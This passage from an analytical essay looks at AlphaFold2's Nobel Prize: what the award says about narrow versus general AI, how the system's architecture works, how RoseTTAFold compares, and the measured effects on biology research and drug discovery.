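| 2026 | Medicine | Karl Deisseroth, Peter Hegemann, Georg Nagel | Light-sensitive proteins and their use to control cells |

The 2026 economics prize honoured models that help governments smooth out booms and recessions, according to the Academy's *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2026* (2026), so it didn't go to AI work either.

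Of these, IceCube comes closest to AI. In its 2024 background on neural networks, the Academy gave an example from the observatory, in which researchers had used a neural network to analyse its data and produce an image of the Milky Way in neutrinos. Two years later Halzen won for the observatory and the discovery of the neutrinos, and the press release did not mention neural networks. That fits a prediction in the *Don't Panic* essay that AI would fade into the background of science as transistors did.

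It would be a mistake to conclude that AI has done little for science since 2024. Kagan made his prize-winning discovery in 1986, and Soai finished his in 2003. If committees keep honouring work of that age, they will get to the AI research of 2026 around the middle of the century. AlphaFold2 was unusually quick. (Grove gives the wait as "a mere two years", but DeepMind presented its results in 2020.)

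Yaghi's laboratory illustrates the delay. He won for materials research from the 1990s, but in July 2026 he described using ChatGPT to grow better crystals. His group gave it a page and a half on their chemistry. Most of its suggestions were obvious, but the group would never have thought of a few of them, and three rounds of experiments produced something more crystalline than anyone had reported. He said this took two weeks instead of ten years. This is one laureate's account of his own laboratory, not a controlled trial, but it is more relevant to general AI than his prize.

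The laureates Grove interviewed also disagreed about what AI would do next, so a Nobel Prize evidently doesn't give scientists a shared view of AI's future. Michael Levitt, a 2013 chemistry laureate, compared Anthropic's Claude Code to a colleague and expected all experiments to be automated in less than ten years. Craig Mello, a medicine laureate, thought AI might eventually run whole research programmes by itself. Stefan Hell said it would not find a cure for cancer, since somebody would have to recognise when it was right and confirm the finding in a laboratory. Yaghi did not expect AI to matter more than people in prize-winning research in his lifetime.

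### How far one success should move anyone

AlphaFold2 is still some evidence about whether narrow tools are enough. A likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence by dividing the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true.

The following numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Let N be the hypothesis that narrow tools can bring most of the scientific benefits people want from AI, and G the hypothesis that most of those benefits need general AI. The observation, E, is that by 2024 some narrow system had achieved something worth a Nobel Prize. If N is true, E was quite likely, say 0.8. But E was also fairly likely if G is true, because even then science would contain a few problems as well suited to a narrow system as protein structure was. Call that 0.6. Then

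P(E | N) / P(E | G) = 0.8 / 0.6 ≈ 1.33.

Someone who began with even odds multiplies them by 1.33, which raises the probability of N slightly, from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or about 57%.

The result depends mostly on the second number:

| P(E) if narrow tools suffice | P(E) if general AI is needed | Likelihood ratio | Probability of N, starting from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 57% |
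| 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 80% |

To move from 50% to 90% confidence, a campaigner would need a likelihood ratio of 9. They would have to claim that, if most of science needs general AI, there was less than a 9% chance of even one narrow success on this scale by 2024. It is hard to see why anyone would believe that. Hassabis, for example, expects general AI to do far more for science than narrow tools, but also thinks protein folding suited a specialised system unusually well.

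The same method works for the claim that the prize vindicates general-AI labs, but with different probabilities. Defenders of that claim would have to compare the chance that a lab aiming at AGI would produce AlphaFold2 with the chance for an equally rich and talented lab without that aim. Both probabilities depend on how DeepMind built the system. The question of how close AGI is would need its own pair of probabilities.

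### What the medal adds

All of this concerns AlphaFold2's success, which was public knowledge long before the prize. DeepMind's results at the CASP contest came out in 2020. The company released the code and a database of predicted structures in July 2021, so biologists had a little over three years to try the system before the award. Anyone who had already moved from 50% to 57% because of that success had very little reason to move again on 9 October 2024. If they applied the ratio of 1.33 a second time, they would reach 64% by counting the same success twice.

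The prize is new evidence only if, given everything already published, the committee was more likely to award it under one hypothesis than under the other. There is no obvious reason why it would be. The committee had to decide whether AlphaFold2 was a great advance in chemistry, and the answer is the same whether or not the rest of science needs general AI. Its members had nominations and confidential expert reports, which the Nobel rules keep secret for 50 years, so they may have known more than the public about how well AlphaFold2's predictions held up in laboratories. That would not have given them extra knowledge about AGI.

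The best reply is that most people are not biologists and had not followed any of this. In 2020 they could read that an AI company had made a historic breakthrough, but AI companies often make such claims, and outsiders could not easily check. A prize is an expert judgement of importance from people who don't work for the company. Even well-informed observers can learn from a prize. Ball had written in an earlier column that AlphaFold was too recent to win, so he learned from the award that the committee considered AlphaFold's value already proven.

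This gives outsiders a good reason to believe that AlphaFold2 matters, but not to believe whatever the laureates say afterwards. Ball himself worried that the physics prize would seem to validate Hinton's views on AI, since Nobels are "notorious for conferring undeserved guru status". The committee's judgement also can't make AlphaFold2 stronger evidence than it already was. In the illustrative example, someone who had never heard of the system before October 2024 and trusted the committee completely would go from 50% to 57%, the same figure an expert could have reached in 2020.

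## How AlphaFold was built and whether it needed a general-AI lab

Defenders and critics of general-AI labs agree that AlphaFold2 is a narrow system but disagree about whether a lab had to be aiming at AGI to build it. Hassabis's main evidence is the order of events, which he describes accurately. According to Fortune (2020), the project goes back to a night-time walk four years before the CASP14 result, in the year AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. But the order doesn't show what the AGI aim contributed, which is easier to judge from how the program works and where its parts came from.

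### From a sequence to a shape

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) described the program in full. A user gives it a protein's sequence of amino acids. Before the neural network runs, standard software searches public databases for related proteins from other organisms and lines them up in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with one row for each protein and one column for each position in the chain.

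The alignment contains clues about the protein's shape. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation that makes one larger may ruin the fit unless the other becomes smaller. Over millions of years of evolution, the columns for such a pair tend to change together, so this pattern suggests that two positions are close in space. The software also searches for related proteins with known structures and passes a few of them to the network as templates.

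The network keeps two arrays of numbers. One has an entry for every position in every aligned sequence. The other has an entry for every pair of positions in the target protein, and each entry represents the network's current estimate of how the two positions relate in space. A stack of 48 blocks, which DeepMind named the Evoformer, repeatedly updates both arrays.

Most of this updating uses attention, the operation that transformers are built around. To update position i, the network takes a weighted average of information from the positions j, with weights

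aᵢⱼ ∝ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√c + bᵢⱼ).

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are lists of c numbers that the network computes from its current entries for i and j. Their product is large when j is relevant to i, and training determines what counts as relevant. A language model relates words in much the same way. The extra term bᵢⱼ comes from the array of pairs, so the network's current estimate of the shape affects which positions exchange information. Each block also uses the alignment to revise the array of pairs.

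The pairs need special treatment because most tables of distances don't describe any possible object. If A is 5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from B, and B is 5 ångströms from C, then A and C can't be more than 10 ångströms apart. Jumper's team therefore arranged the updates in triangles. To revise its entry for A and C, the network combines its entries for A and B and for B and C, for every possible B. The network can still break the distance rule, but this arrangement makes the rule much easier to learn.

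Next, the structure module turns the arrays into coordinates. It treats the backbone of each amino acid as a small rigid triangle with its own position and orientation, starts with all the triangles at one point, and moves them into place over several rounds. Because moving one part of a connected chain would also move everything further down, the module lets the triangles separate at this stage so that it can adjust them all at once. At the end, a conventional physics program repairs bad bonds and overlapping atoms, but this doesn't make the structure more accurate.

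The network then feeds its output back into itself and makes four passes in all. Jumper and colleagues extracted the predicted structure after every block of every pass, which gave 192 structures for each protein. For one transporter protein, the right shape appeared within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes Covid, the network rearranged the pieces several times and needed nearly its full depth.

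AlphaFold2 also gives every amino acid a confidence score, which estimates how well that part of the prediction will match an experiment. On 10,795 protein chains newer than anything in the training data, the score had a correlation of 0.76 with the actual accuracy. Biologists can use the score to see which parts of a prediction to distrust.

### Training and the CASP14 results

During training, the program lines up each predicted amino acid in turn with its true position and measures how far all the predicted atoms then are from their true positions. Backpropagation then adjusts the whole network to reduce these errors.

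DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) reports training on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, roughly the size of the whole archive at the time. The version in the *Nature* paper trained only on structures released by the end of April 2018, so the real number was probably somewhat lower. Hassabis has since said it was about 150,000.

DeepMind then got more out of these data in two ways. It hid or altered some of the letters in the alignments and had the network fill in the originals, a training method that Google's language model BERT had made popular. It also used an early version of AlphaFold2, itself trained on laboratory data, to predict structures for about 356,000 sequences. It kept the most confident predictions and trained a new network from scratch, drawing three-quarters of its examples from them. Jumper and colleagues reported that the laboratory structures alone were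 enough for high accuracy and that adding the predicted ones improved it considerably.

Training one AlphaFold model took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's own AI chips. DeepMind compared this to running 100 to 200 graphics processors for a few weeks, and called it "relatively modest" by the standards of large AI models. The figure covers only the final training, though, and four years of experiments must have used far more computing power.

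At CASP14, the 2020 contest, AlphaFold2 was far ahead of everyone else. The table combines the prediction errors reported by Jumper and colleagues with the official ranking in CASP's *TS Analysis*, which adds up how many standard deviations each entry scored above the average on each target.

| CASP14 measure | AlphaFold2 | Next best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median error, backbone | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |
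| Median error, all atoms | 1.5 Å | 3.5 Å |
| Total score in CASP's ranking | 244.0 | 90.8 |

The errors in the table leave out the worst-predicted 5% of each protein. With everything included, DeepMind put AlphaFold2's typical error at about 1.6 ångströms, still about the width of an atom. On CASP's 100-point accuracy scale, where about 90 is as good as an experiment, AlphaFold2's median was 92.4 overall and 87.0 on the hardest targets. The contest's organisers found only four targets on which any other group scored higher (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*).

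DeepMind's entry had some human help. In *AlphaFold 2*, their slides for the CASP conference, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2020) explained that they had folded one very long protein in four parts and had added five sequences by hand to the alignment for ORF8. But AlphaFold was still accurate without such help, with a median backbone error of 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 more recent protein chains that had no close relative in the training data.

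### Marcus's hybrid reading

Marcus called the award for AlphaFold2 the first Nobel Prize for neurosymbolic AI. He contrasted the system with the "end-to-end" tradition, in which one big network goes straight from input to output. In his view, DeepMind had embedded a custom-built network in "quite a lot classical symbolic machinery" for combining information and for search.

AlphaFold2 uses conventional software before and after its neural network. The physics program at the end contributes nothing to accuracy, but the search for related sequences at the start matters a great deal. Accuracy drops substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, and when Jumper and colleagues removed two of the sequence databases, the average score on the CASP14 proteins fell by 6.1 points. However, the search software only fetches data. It contains no rules about how proteins fold and does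 no reasoning about them. A single network handles every step from the alignment to the coordinates, and all of its parts are trained together.

DeepMind's team had described the design in almost the opposite way to Marcus. Jumper and colleagues told the CASP conference that physical insights were "built into the network structure, not just a process around it". They listed building geometry into the architecture "instead of a search process" among the things that had gone well. Marcus's description better fits the 2018 version of AlphaFold, in which a network predicted the distances between amino acids and a separate optimisation procedure then searched for a shape to match them.

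In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis called AlphaFold2 "a hybrid system" and a "full end-to-end system" on the same slide. Both descriptions are accurate. "End-to-end" describes how the network learns: training uses errors in the final structure to adjust every layer back to the input. "Hybrid" refers to the knowledge of evolution and physics that the designers built into the architecture, such as the triangle operations. A definition of neurosymbolic AI broad enough to cover any network that works alongside ordinary software would also cover a chatbot that can run a web search, so applying it to AlphaFold2 would reveal little about the system.

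Marcus is right that AlphaFold2 succeeded because of a design specialised for proteins, and not just because a generic network was given enough data. When its designers removed components one at a time, they found that many contributed to its accuracy. They also credit the built-in geometry with letting the network learn efficiently from limited data. Large language models, by contrast, improved mostly by applying far more data and computing to a fairly generic design. AlphaFold2's success is therefore evidence for careful specialised design, and only weak evidence that scaling up general models will solve problems like protein structure prediction.

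### Where the ingredients came from

All of the data were public. At a press briefing on the day of the award, Jumper said of the Protein Data Bank that "each data point is years of effort from someone", as Scientific American reported. Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University and Johannes Söding created one of the largest sequence databases used, with more than two billion sequences. Steinegger also co-wrote the *Nature* paper.

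The idea of inferring a protein's shape from its evolution also came from outside DeepMind, and the CASP organisers date it to 1994. Between 2000 and 2014, only about 20% of the best methods' most confident long-range contact predictions were right. Better statistics raised this to just under 50% in 2016, and deep learning raised it to about 70% in 2018. So the field was already improving quickly when DeepMind arrived. Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote that DeepMind's 2018 methods were directly built on ideas from the CASP community, and that in 2020 DeepMind very effectively implemented insights of its own.

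David Jones of University College London, who worked with DeepMind on the first AlphaFold, doesn't think AlphaFold involved "any radical change in the underlying science that wasn't already in place". He credits DeepMind for how seamlessly it put the pieces together.

The general methods were also available to anyone. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017 as a tool for translating text. University researchers had even tried training a single network to go from sequence to coordinates. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who had built one of the first such networks, admits in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (AlQuraishi, 2020) that neither his version nor a rival one could compete with the best methods of the time. He suspects that leaving out most of the evolutionary information was a strategic mistake.

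DeepMind used other people's parts, but it also added new ones that worked, including the triangle updates, the two-way exchange between alignment and pairs, and the structure module's loose pieces. Jumper rejected the idea that the AI did it all by itself, saying it wasn't as if "we pressed the AI button, and then we all went home". His team spent years trying ways to build biologists' knowledge of proteins into a network. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, similarly describes Jumper and Hassabis adding new machine learning to decades of laboratory work and gradually improving statistics, with "explosive" results.

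DeepMind also supplied a much larger team than a normal academic group. The *Nature* paper has 34 authors, all but one of them at DeepMind, and the company worked on the problem for four years. The CASP organisers describe DeepMind's expertise in deep learning as unparalleled, but they are unsure whether its computing power was beyond a university's reach. They also think the other contestants together probably had far more people and computing power than DeepMind, but split among many small, competing groups. They drew a lesson for science funders, particularly in the United States, where the funding system encourages small projects.

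Experience from AlphaGo is harder to find in AlphaFold2, which learned from examples with known answers and uses neither AlphaGo's self-play nor its search. David Silver, the first author of the AlphaGo paper, is also an author of the AlphaFold2 paper, but the CASP slides don't list him among the 19 people who contributed equally to the work. Hassabis thanked the AlphaGo teams at the end of his Nobel lecture, and their success probably gave DeepMind confidence, money and good engineering habits.

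### RoseTTAFold and the counterfactual

David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which had finished second at CASP14, came closest to testing whether anyone else could have built a system like AlphaFold. DeepMind presented its method at the conference on 1 December 2020 but published no paper or code for another seven months. Baker's group set out to see whether AlphaFold's level of accuracy was possible "outside of a world-leading deep learning company" (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021, *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*).

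They called their program RoseTTAFold, and they were open about what they took from DeepMind's talk. They list five ideas:

- starting from the raw alignment instead of statistics that summarise it
- using attention instead of the convolutions common in image recognition
- passing information back and forth between the sequences and the distances
- refining the atoms' coordinates directly, with a network that handles rotations in space correctly
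- training everything end to end

The talk gave the ideas but not the details, so Baek and colleagues experimented with many ways to connect the parts. They also gave their network, RoseTTAFold, a third track that processes three-dimensional coordinates alongside the sequences and pairs from early on. AlphaFold2 works on coordinates only after it has finished with the sequences and pairs.

By 15 May 2021, less than six months after the talk, RoseTTAFold was running in CAMEO, a continuous blind test based on new entries to the Protein Data Bank. Over the next five weeks it outperformed every other server in the test on 69 medium and hard targets. Its paper came out on 15 July, the same day as DeepMind's. RoseTTAFold clearly outperformed every CASP14 entry except AlphaFold2, and it helped solve four crystal structures that earlier methods had failed to solve. It also predicted complexes of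 several proteins directly from their sequences, which DeepMind's paper left to a future system.

RoseTTAFold was still less accurate than AlphaFold2. Baek and colleagues suggested that their hardware might be one reason, because memory limits forced them to train on pieces of 260 amino acids. The 2022 contest took place about a year after DeepMind made its code and paper public. When every program was run on its default settings on that contest's targets, AlphaFold2 was still well ahead of all the others, according to Proteopedia's *Theoretical models*. ESMFold, a newer program from Meta, came second and beat RoseTTAFold on more than 80% of the targets.

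This shows that a good university laboratory could get most of the way within months once it knew roughly what to do, but not that it would have got there first. Perhaps the most valuable thing DeepMind disclosed was that the problem could be solved at all. AlQuraishi complained that the CASP14 presentation "barely resembled a methods talk", but he also argued that the result had changed the problem. Nobody had known whether any method could reach this accuracy. Once DeepMind had reached it, much of the remaining work was engineering, which may be very hard but which competent people know how to approach.

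His forecasts give a rough idea of how long the field would have taken. In 2018 he did not expect accuracy above 90 on most CASP targets until the late 2020s. He had also forecast a typical error of 4 ångströms by 2022, and he thought the best group after DeepMind in 2020 was about on that schedule. One expert's forecast is weak evidence, especially since he had just badly underestimated progress. But Venki Ramakrishnan, then president of the Royal Society, said the advance came decades before many people in the field would have predicted.

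There are reasons to think the wait would have been shorter than that. Other researchers were already applying attention to protein sequences in 2020. The record after the 2018 contest also suggests that academics catch up fast. By 2020 several groups had passed the first AlphaFold, even though DeepMind had released no code at the 2018 conference and published the full details only months later. Without DeepMind, somebody would plausibly have reached AlphaFold2's accuracy a few years later, perhaps in the mid-2020s. DeepMind deserves the credit for saving those years, which was a major achievement.

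It is much less clear that the AGI aim deserves the credit. Baker's laboratory differed from DeepMind in size, hardware and experience with deep learning as well as in its goals, so any of these could explain the gap between the two programs. Isolating the effect of the AGI aim would require a comparison with an equally rich and talented lab that had no interest in AGI, and there was no such lab in the contest. Being a large technology company was not enough, since an entry from Baidu came 85th out of 146, though Baidu may not have put many people on it. OpenAI also aimed at AGI in 2020 but doesn't appear in the CASP14 ranking, so that aim did not automatically lead a company to work on proteins.

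The best argument for the AGI aim is that it is why these people were in one place. Hassabis founded DeepMind to build AGI, and that goal probably attracted some very able researchers and the investors who paid them. The company could then put a large team on a problem that earned it nothing for four years. This is plausible, but an ambitious institute for AI in science might have attracted many of the same people. DeepMind's own presentation at CASP14 described the company as on a "long-term mission to advance scientific progress" and didn't mention AGI. (The audience was mostly structural biologists, so this may have been tact.)

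The fact that a lab aiming at AGI built AlphaFold2 is only weak evidence that the aim matters. Suppose, for illustration, that such a lab had a 10% chance of producing AlphaFold2 by 2020, and an equally well-equipped lab without that aim had an 8% chance. The likelihood ratio is 1.25, so someone who started with even odds that the aim matters would move to about 56%. To reach 80%, they would need to think the aim made success four times as likely, and nothing in AlphaFold2's design suggests that.

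### Hassabis's three conditions

Hassabis has a clear account of which problems suit this sort of AI, and it implies that AlphaFold's success will carry over to some problems and not others. In his Nobel lecture, and more fully in Hassabis and Manyika's *Daedalus* conversation, he named three conditions:

1. The problem involves a vast number of possible combinations, too many to try one by one.
2. There is a clear objective, so that a program can tell better answers from worse ones.
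3. There are enough data to learn from, or an accurate and efficient simulator that can produce more, and ideally both.

Protein structure meets all three. The vast number of possible shapes made the problem hard. Hassabis gives free energy as an example of an objective in a natural system, because a protein tends to settle into the shape with the lowest energy. AlphaFold2's training objective, however, was to match structures that laboratories had already found, and it never calculates free energy. The Protein Data Bank therefore supplied both the objective and the data.

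Finding mathematical proofs is another problem that fits. There are endless possible chains of reasoning, and the objective is clear because a computer can check whether a formal proof is valid. The checker also serves as a simulator, since a program can try any number of proofs and learn from those that pass. However, the checker gives only a pass or a fail, so a program gets no credit for coming close. Hassabis described a Gemini model that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By his account, it translated each problem into formal language and worked on the proof until it was verifiably correct. A system like that reuses the general approach of learning and then searching, but not AlphaFold2's triangles or structure module.

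Choosing which theorem is worth proving, however, does not meet Hassabis's second condition, because nobody has a formula for how interesting a conjecture is. He regards asking the right question as the hardest part of science.

Deep learning's failure on RNA is more revealing, because the problem so closely resembles the protein one. RNA molecules are also chains that fold into complicated shapes, with an enormous number of possibilities, and the aim is again to match what laboratories find. CASP added RNA in 2022 in the hope that deep learning would do for it what it had done for proteins. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) reported in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that almost all predictions for the 42 RNA targets in the 2024 contest were poor unless a related structure was already known. The best deep-learning methods did no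 better than traditional ones. AlphaFold3, DeepMind's successor to AlphaFold2, also handles RNA, but it did worse than the leading group, which combined deep learning with a traditional approach.

For single proteins, the same report found that prediction accuracy had probably reached the limit set by experimental error. The organisers think RNA predictions are less accurate mainly because the Protein Data Bank contains far fewer RNA structures. They acknowledge that RNA may also be harder to predict because its parts interact differently.

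A similar problem arises even among proteins. An antibody and its target don't evolve together the way parts of one protein do, so the sequence alignment provides little information about how they fit. The group that did best on antibody complexes in 2024 combined AlphaFold with an older physics-based method, but its results were still poor for three of the eight complexes.

The obvious remedy for the shortage of known RNA structures is to determine many more in the laboratory, as biologists did for proteins over several decades. A more general AI system would start from the same small archive, so it would have an advantage only if it could learn much more from each structure or help laboratories produce new ones faster.

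## What AlphaFold has changed in science and medicine

Campaigners for narrow tools and defenders of general-AI labs both assume that AlphaFold2 has brought large benefits. They are probably right about basic biology. There is little to measure in medicine yet, and economists who looked for an effect on early drug research didn't find one.

### Users and papers

The Academy gave a figure of two million users in October 2024, and Manyika and Hassabis gave one of more than three million researchers in February 2026. *AlphaFold two years on*, a review by three DeepMind researchers (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024), reported 1.34 million unique visitors to the database. Totals like these group together very different people, since a visitor might be a biologist who relies on the database every day or a student who once looked up a single protein.

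Published research is a better guide, though the total depends on what counts as a connection. Innovation Growth Lab (2025) connected about 550,000 publications to AlphaFold2, directly or indirectly. Most of those connections must be indirect, because the main AlphaFold2 paper had only about 47,000 citations in the spring of 2026, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* by the economists Hill and Stein (2026). They also report that by 2024 about 2% of all papers on proteins cited AlphaFold2 or its database. Almost no academic paper is cited by 2% of the papers in such a large field, and Hill and Stein suspect that many users don't cite it.

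### Laboratories kept doing experiments

Hill and Stein found no drop in experimental work on protein structures after July 2021, when DeepMind released its first 365,000 predictions. A drop would be expected if a prediction were as good as an experiment. Their sample was 61,638 structures that researchers added to the Protein Data Bank between 2017 and early 2024. More than 60% of the last structures in the sample came from data collected after the release, so laboratories were not just finishing old projects. Leading journals kept publishing this work at about the same rate.

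AlphaFold has changed how researchers determine protein structures by experiment. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, they fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and work out which structure produced the resulting pattern. This is much easier if they can start from the known structure of a similar protein, a technique called molecular replacement. Before AlphaFold2, researchers were about 40 percentage points less likely to use this technique when no similar structure was known. By early 2024 the gap was under ten points, and more than half of the molecular replacements done without a similar known structure started from an AlphaFold prediction.

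There are good scientific reasons to keep doing experiments. Hill and Stein cite a careful comparison of about 100 proteins in which roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold2 placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of position. AlphaFold2 also usually predicts a protein's default shape, whereas a drug designer may need its shape with a particular molecule attached. But Hill and Stein also raise the possibility that structural biologists may carry on with experiments past the point where the results are useful because they have spent years learning to do them.

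A widely repeated survey result is consistent with this but needs careful reading. *What Was AlphaFold?*, a critical essay from the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, part of the North Carolina branch of an American professors' association, quotes Hill and Stein as finding that only 6% of structural biologists always or mostly trust predictions enough to skip experimental validation. Another 42% usually don't, and 29% never do. Hill and Stein's April 2026 working paper contains no survey, so the essay seems to quote a different version. The essay also overstates the result by concluding that only 6% trust AlphaFold's findings. Structural biologists check structures as part of their job, and they can find a prediction very useful and still want to check it.

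### Which proteins scientists study

AlphaFold2 gave biologists a lot of new information about some proteins and very little about others, and Hill and Stein used this difference to estimate its effect on other research. They took 546,646 proteins from SwissProt, a list that biologists curate by hand. About 8% already had a structure from a laboratory, so a prediction added little. The other 92% went from having no structure of their own to a predicted one, most of them within months. Hill and Stein then tracked papers about each group, excluding those that reported structures.

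The solved proteins are a rather awkward comparison group, because biologists had solved the proteins they cared about most. In 2017–2020 the average solved protein had nearly nine times as many papers as the average unsolved one. Hill and Stein therefore compared growth rates instead of numbers of papers:

effect = (unsolved after ÷ unsolved before) ÷ (solved after ÷ solved before).

By the simplest count, the number of papers published per year after 2021 fell to 61% of its earlier level for solved proteins and 71% for unsolved ones. That is a 16% rise for unsolved proteins relative to solved ones (0.71 / 0.61 = 1.16). Two other ways of counting papers about several proteins give rises of 22% and 25%, and by 2024 the estimates had reached 35% to 40%.

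So recorded research fell in both groups, and "rose" means that it fell less for the unsolved proteins. The fall is probably not real, since SwissProt's curators take a long time to add new papers. But then the estimate is accurate only if the curators are equally far behind on both groups. If they added papers sooner for proteins that AlphaFold2 had made interesting, the true effect is smaller than the estimate.

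Other evidence also suggests that the effect is real. The two groups followed similar trends before the release, and by 2024 papers about unsolved proteins cited AlphaFold about 50% more often than papers about solved ones. Hill and Stein also cite the work of the biologist Andrea Pauli, whose laboratory studies how sperm and egg fuse in zebrafish. Her group knew that a protein on the egg was essential but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's structure for a different protein, which nobody had connected with reproduction, led them to propose that three sperm proteins join together to make this recognition possible. They tested the idea in the laboratory and published it in *Cell*.

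The AAUP-NC essay puts the rise at 23% to 32%, but the working paper puts it at 16% to 25%. NBER, which issued the paper, repeated the lower range in August in its summary, *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026). The lower range is safer to quote.

Economists disagree about whether AlphaFold2 has also broadened laboratory work on structures. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared proteins by how much of each AlphaFold2 predicts with high confidence. For a protein predicted entirely with high confidence, new structures rose by 41%, but these were mostly further studies of proteins that already had one. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and structures with new kinds of fold became less common. These results are hard to reconcile with Hill and Stein's finding that AlphaFold's average confidence in the proteins that laboratories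 solve had barely changed. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, however, tracked 245,396 structures and found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold2. Both findings could be true, because the study of novel proteins could have stopped declining without starting to rise.

The disagreement matters for future narrow tools because today's experiments are the training data for the next AlphaFold. Mohnen and Gans argue that laboratories have little reason to consider this when they choose which proteins to study. Further work on familiar proteins provides valuable examples of how proteins move and bind to other molecules, but it doesn't help later systems with unexplored protein families.

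### A billion years of doctoral time

Hassabis and Manyika got their billion years of PhD time from a short sum:

200 million structures × 5 years each = 1 billion years.

It assumes that somebody would have wanted every one of those structures. In half a century biologists solved about 130,000 different proteins, less than 0.1% of those known, and they mostly chose the ones that mattered to them. Even on SwissProt's selective list, only 11% of the unsolved proteins had a single paper about them in 2017–2020. Counting only proteins that scientists had shown some interest in makes an enormous difference:

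| Proteins counted | Number | Doctoral years at 5 each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every protein with a prediction | 200 million | 1 billion |
| Unsolved proteins in Hill and Stein's SwissProt sample | 502,791 | 2.5 million |
| Those with at least one paper in 2017–2020 | about 55,000 | about 280,000 |

The last row is too strict, because part of AlphaFold2's value is drawing attention to proteins nobody was studying. But the true figure is probably far closer to the bottom of the table than to the top.

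The estimate of five years per structure is also doubtful. Laboratories added about 8,500 structures a year in Hill and Stein's sample. At five years each, that would have kept about 42,500 doctoral students busy at any one time, which seems far too many. Many of those structures were of proteins similar to ones already solved, though, and new proteins can be much harder. Mohnen and Gans put the work at months to years per structure, and note that a large American programme deposited structures in the Protein Data Bank for fewer than 3% of its chosen proteins. Some of the 200 million structures might never be solved experimentally.

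Finally, the sum treats a prediction as equal to an experiment. Structural biologists are still doing about as many experiments as before, which suggests that they don't consider the two equal. The billion years is a vivid way to explain why nobody could have mapped all known proteins in the laboratory, but since the experiments have continued, it isn't an estimate of labour saved. AlphaFold gave biologists information that would otherwise not have existed, and the value of that information depends on how they use it.

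### Where the medicines are

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein and changing what it does. Once scientists have good reason to think a protein is involved in a disease, they test large numbers of small molecules to see which ones bind to it. Knowing the protein's structure should help, since they can screen molecules on a computer first and then adjust the promising ones to fit. If AlphaFold2 were speeding up drug discovery, these binding tests would be one of the first places to see the effect.

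Hill and Stein looked for this in ChEMBL, a public database of such tests, using the same comparison between solved and unsolved proteins. They estimated a relative rise of 2%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 34%, so the true effect could be as large as the one on basic research. Drug companies also keep many of their tests private, so the database would miss any effect on those.

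The AAUP-NC essay reports a similar result for patents, with no significant change up to 2025 and then a 5% to 10% rise in patents that mention previously unsolved proteins. The April working paper doesn't include that test either, so the claim that AlphaFold2 has had little effect on patents is second-hand for now.

Hill and Stein think the more likely explanation is that a structure isn't enough to start a drug programme when nobody knows what the protein does in the body. They doubt that biologists had already solved the structures of the proteins worth targeting, citing a US government programme's estimate that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, of which approved drugs target only about 15%. Finding out what a protein does takes experiments on cells and animals. Their data suggest that this work has begun, because papers linking previously unsolved proteins to disease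 had increased sharply by 2024.

Isomorphic Labs, Hassabis's drug company, is the most direct test of whether AlphaFold leads to medicines. Its progress has been slower than he expected. In 2025 he said it would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. That July its then president, Colin Murdoch, told Fortune that the company was getting ready to test its drugs in people (Nolan, 2025). In April 2026 his successor, Max Jaderberg, said it was "gearing up to go into the clinic", according to *AI-Designed Drugs by a DeepMind Spinoff Are Headed to Human Trials*. On 17 November Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding and positive preclinical results in cancer and immunology, but its first drugs had not yet entered trials.

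Investors don't seem worried about Isomorphic Labs, which has now raised $7.7 billion in three rounds, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). Even the computational part of drug design requires more than a protein's shape, and much of the company's work has gone into things that AlphaFold2 can't do. AlphaFold3 added predictions of how proteins fit together with small molecules, and in February 2026 Isomorphic Labs described a newer system that it said was more than twice as accurate on a hard test of such predictions. That system also estimates how tightly a molecule will bind, which helps chemists decide which molecules are worth making.

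Other companies are further ahead, but no drug discovered or designed by AI had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval was zasocitinib, with an FDA decision due in early 2027. Its discoverer, Nimbus, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, so people dispute whether the drug counts as an AI drug. Its approval would be only weak evidence of AlphaFold's effect on medicine.

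Most drugs that enter trials also fail. According to FDA figures cited in the tracker, about 70% of drugs pass the first phase, 33% pass the second and 25% to 30% pass the third. Multiplying these rates gives a drug about a 6% chance of passing all three. If Isomorphic's drugs succeed at the average rate, the company would need about 11 in trials for an even chance that at least one passes.

### Why it may be too early to tell

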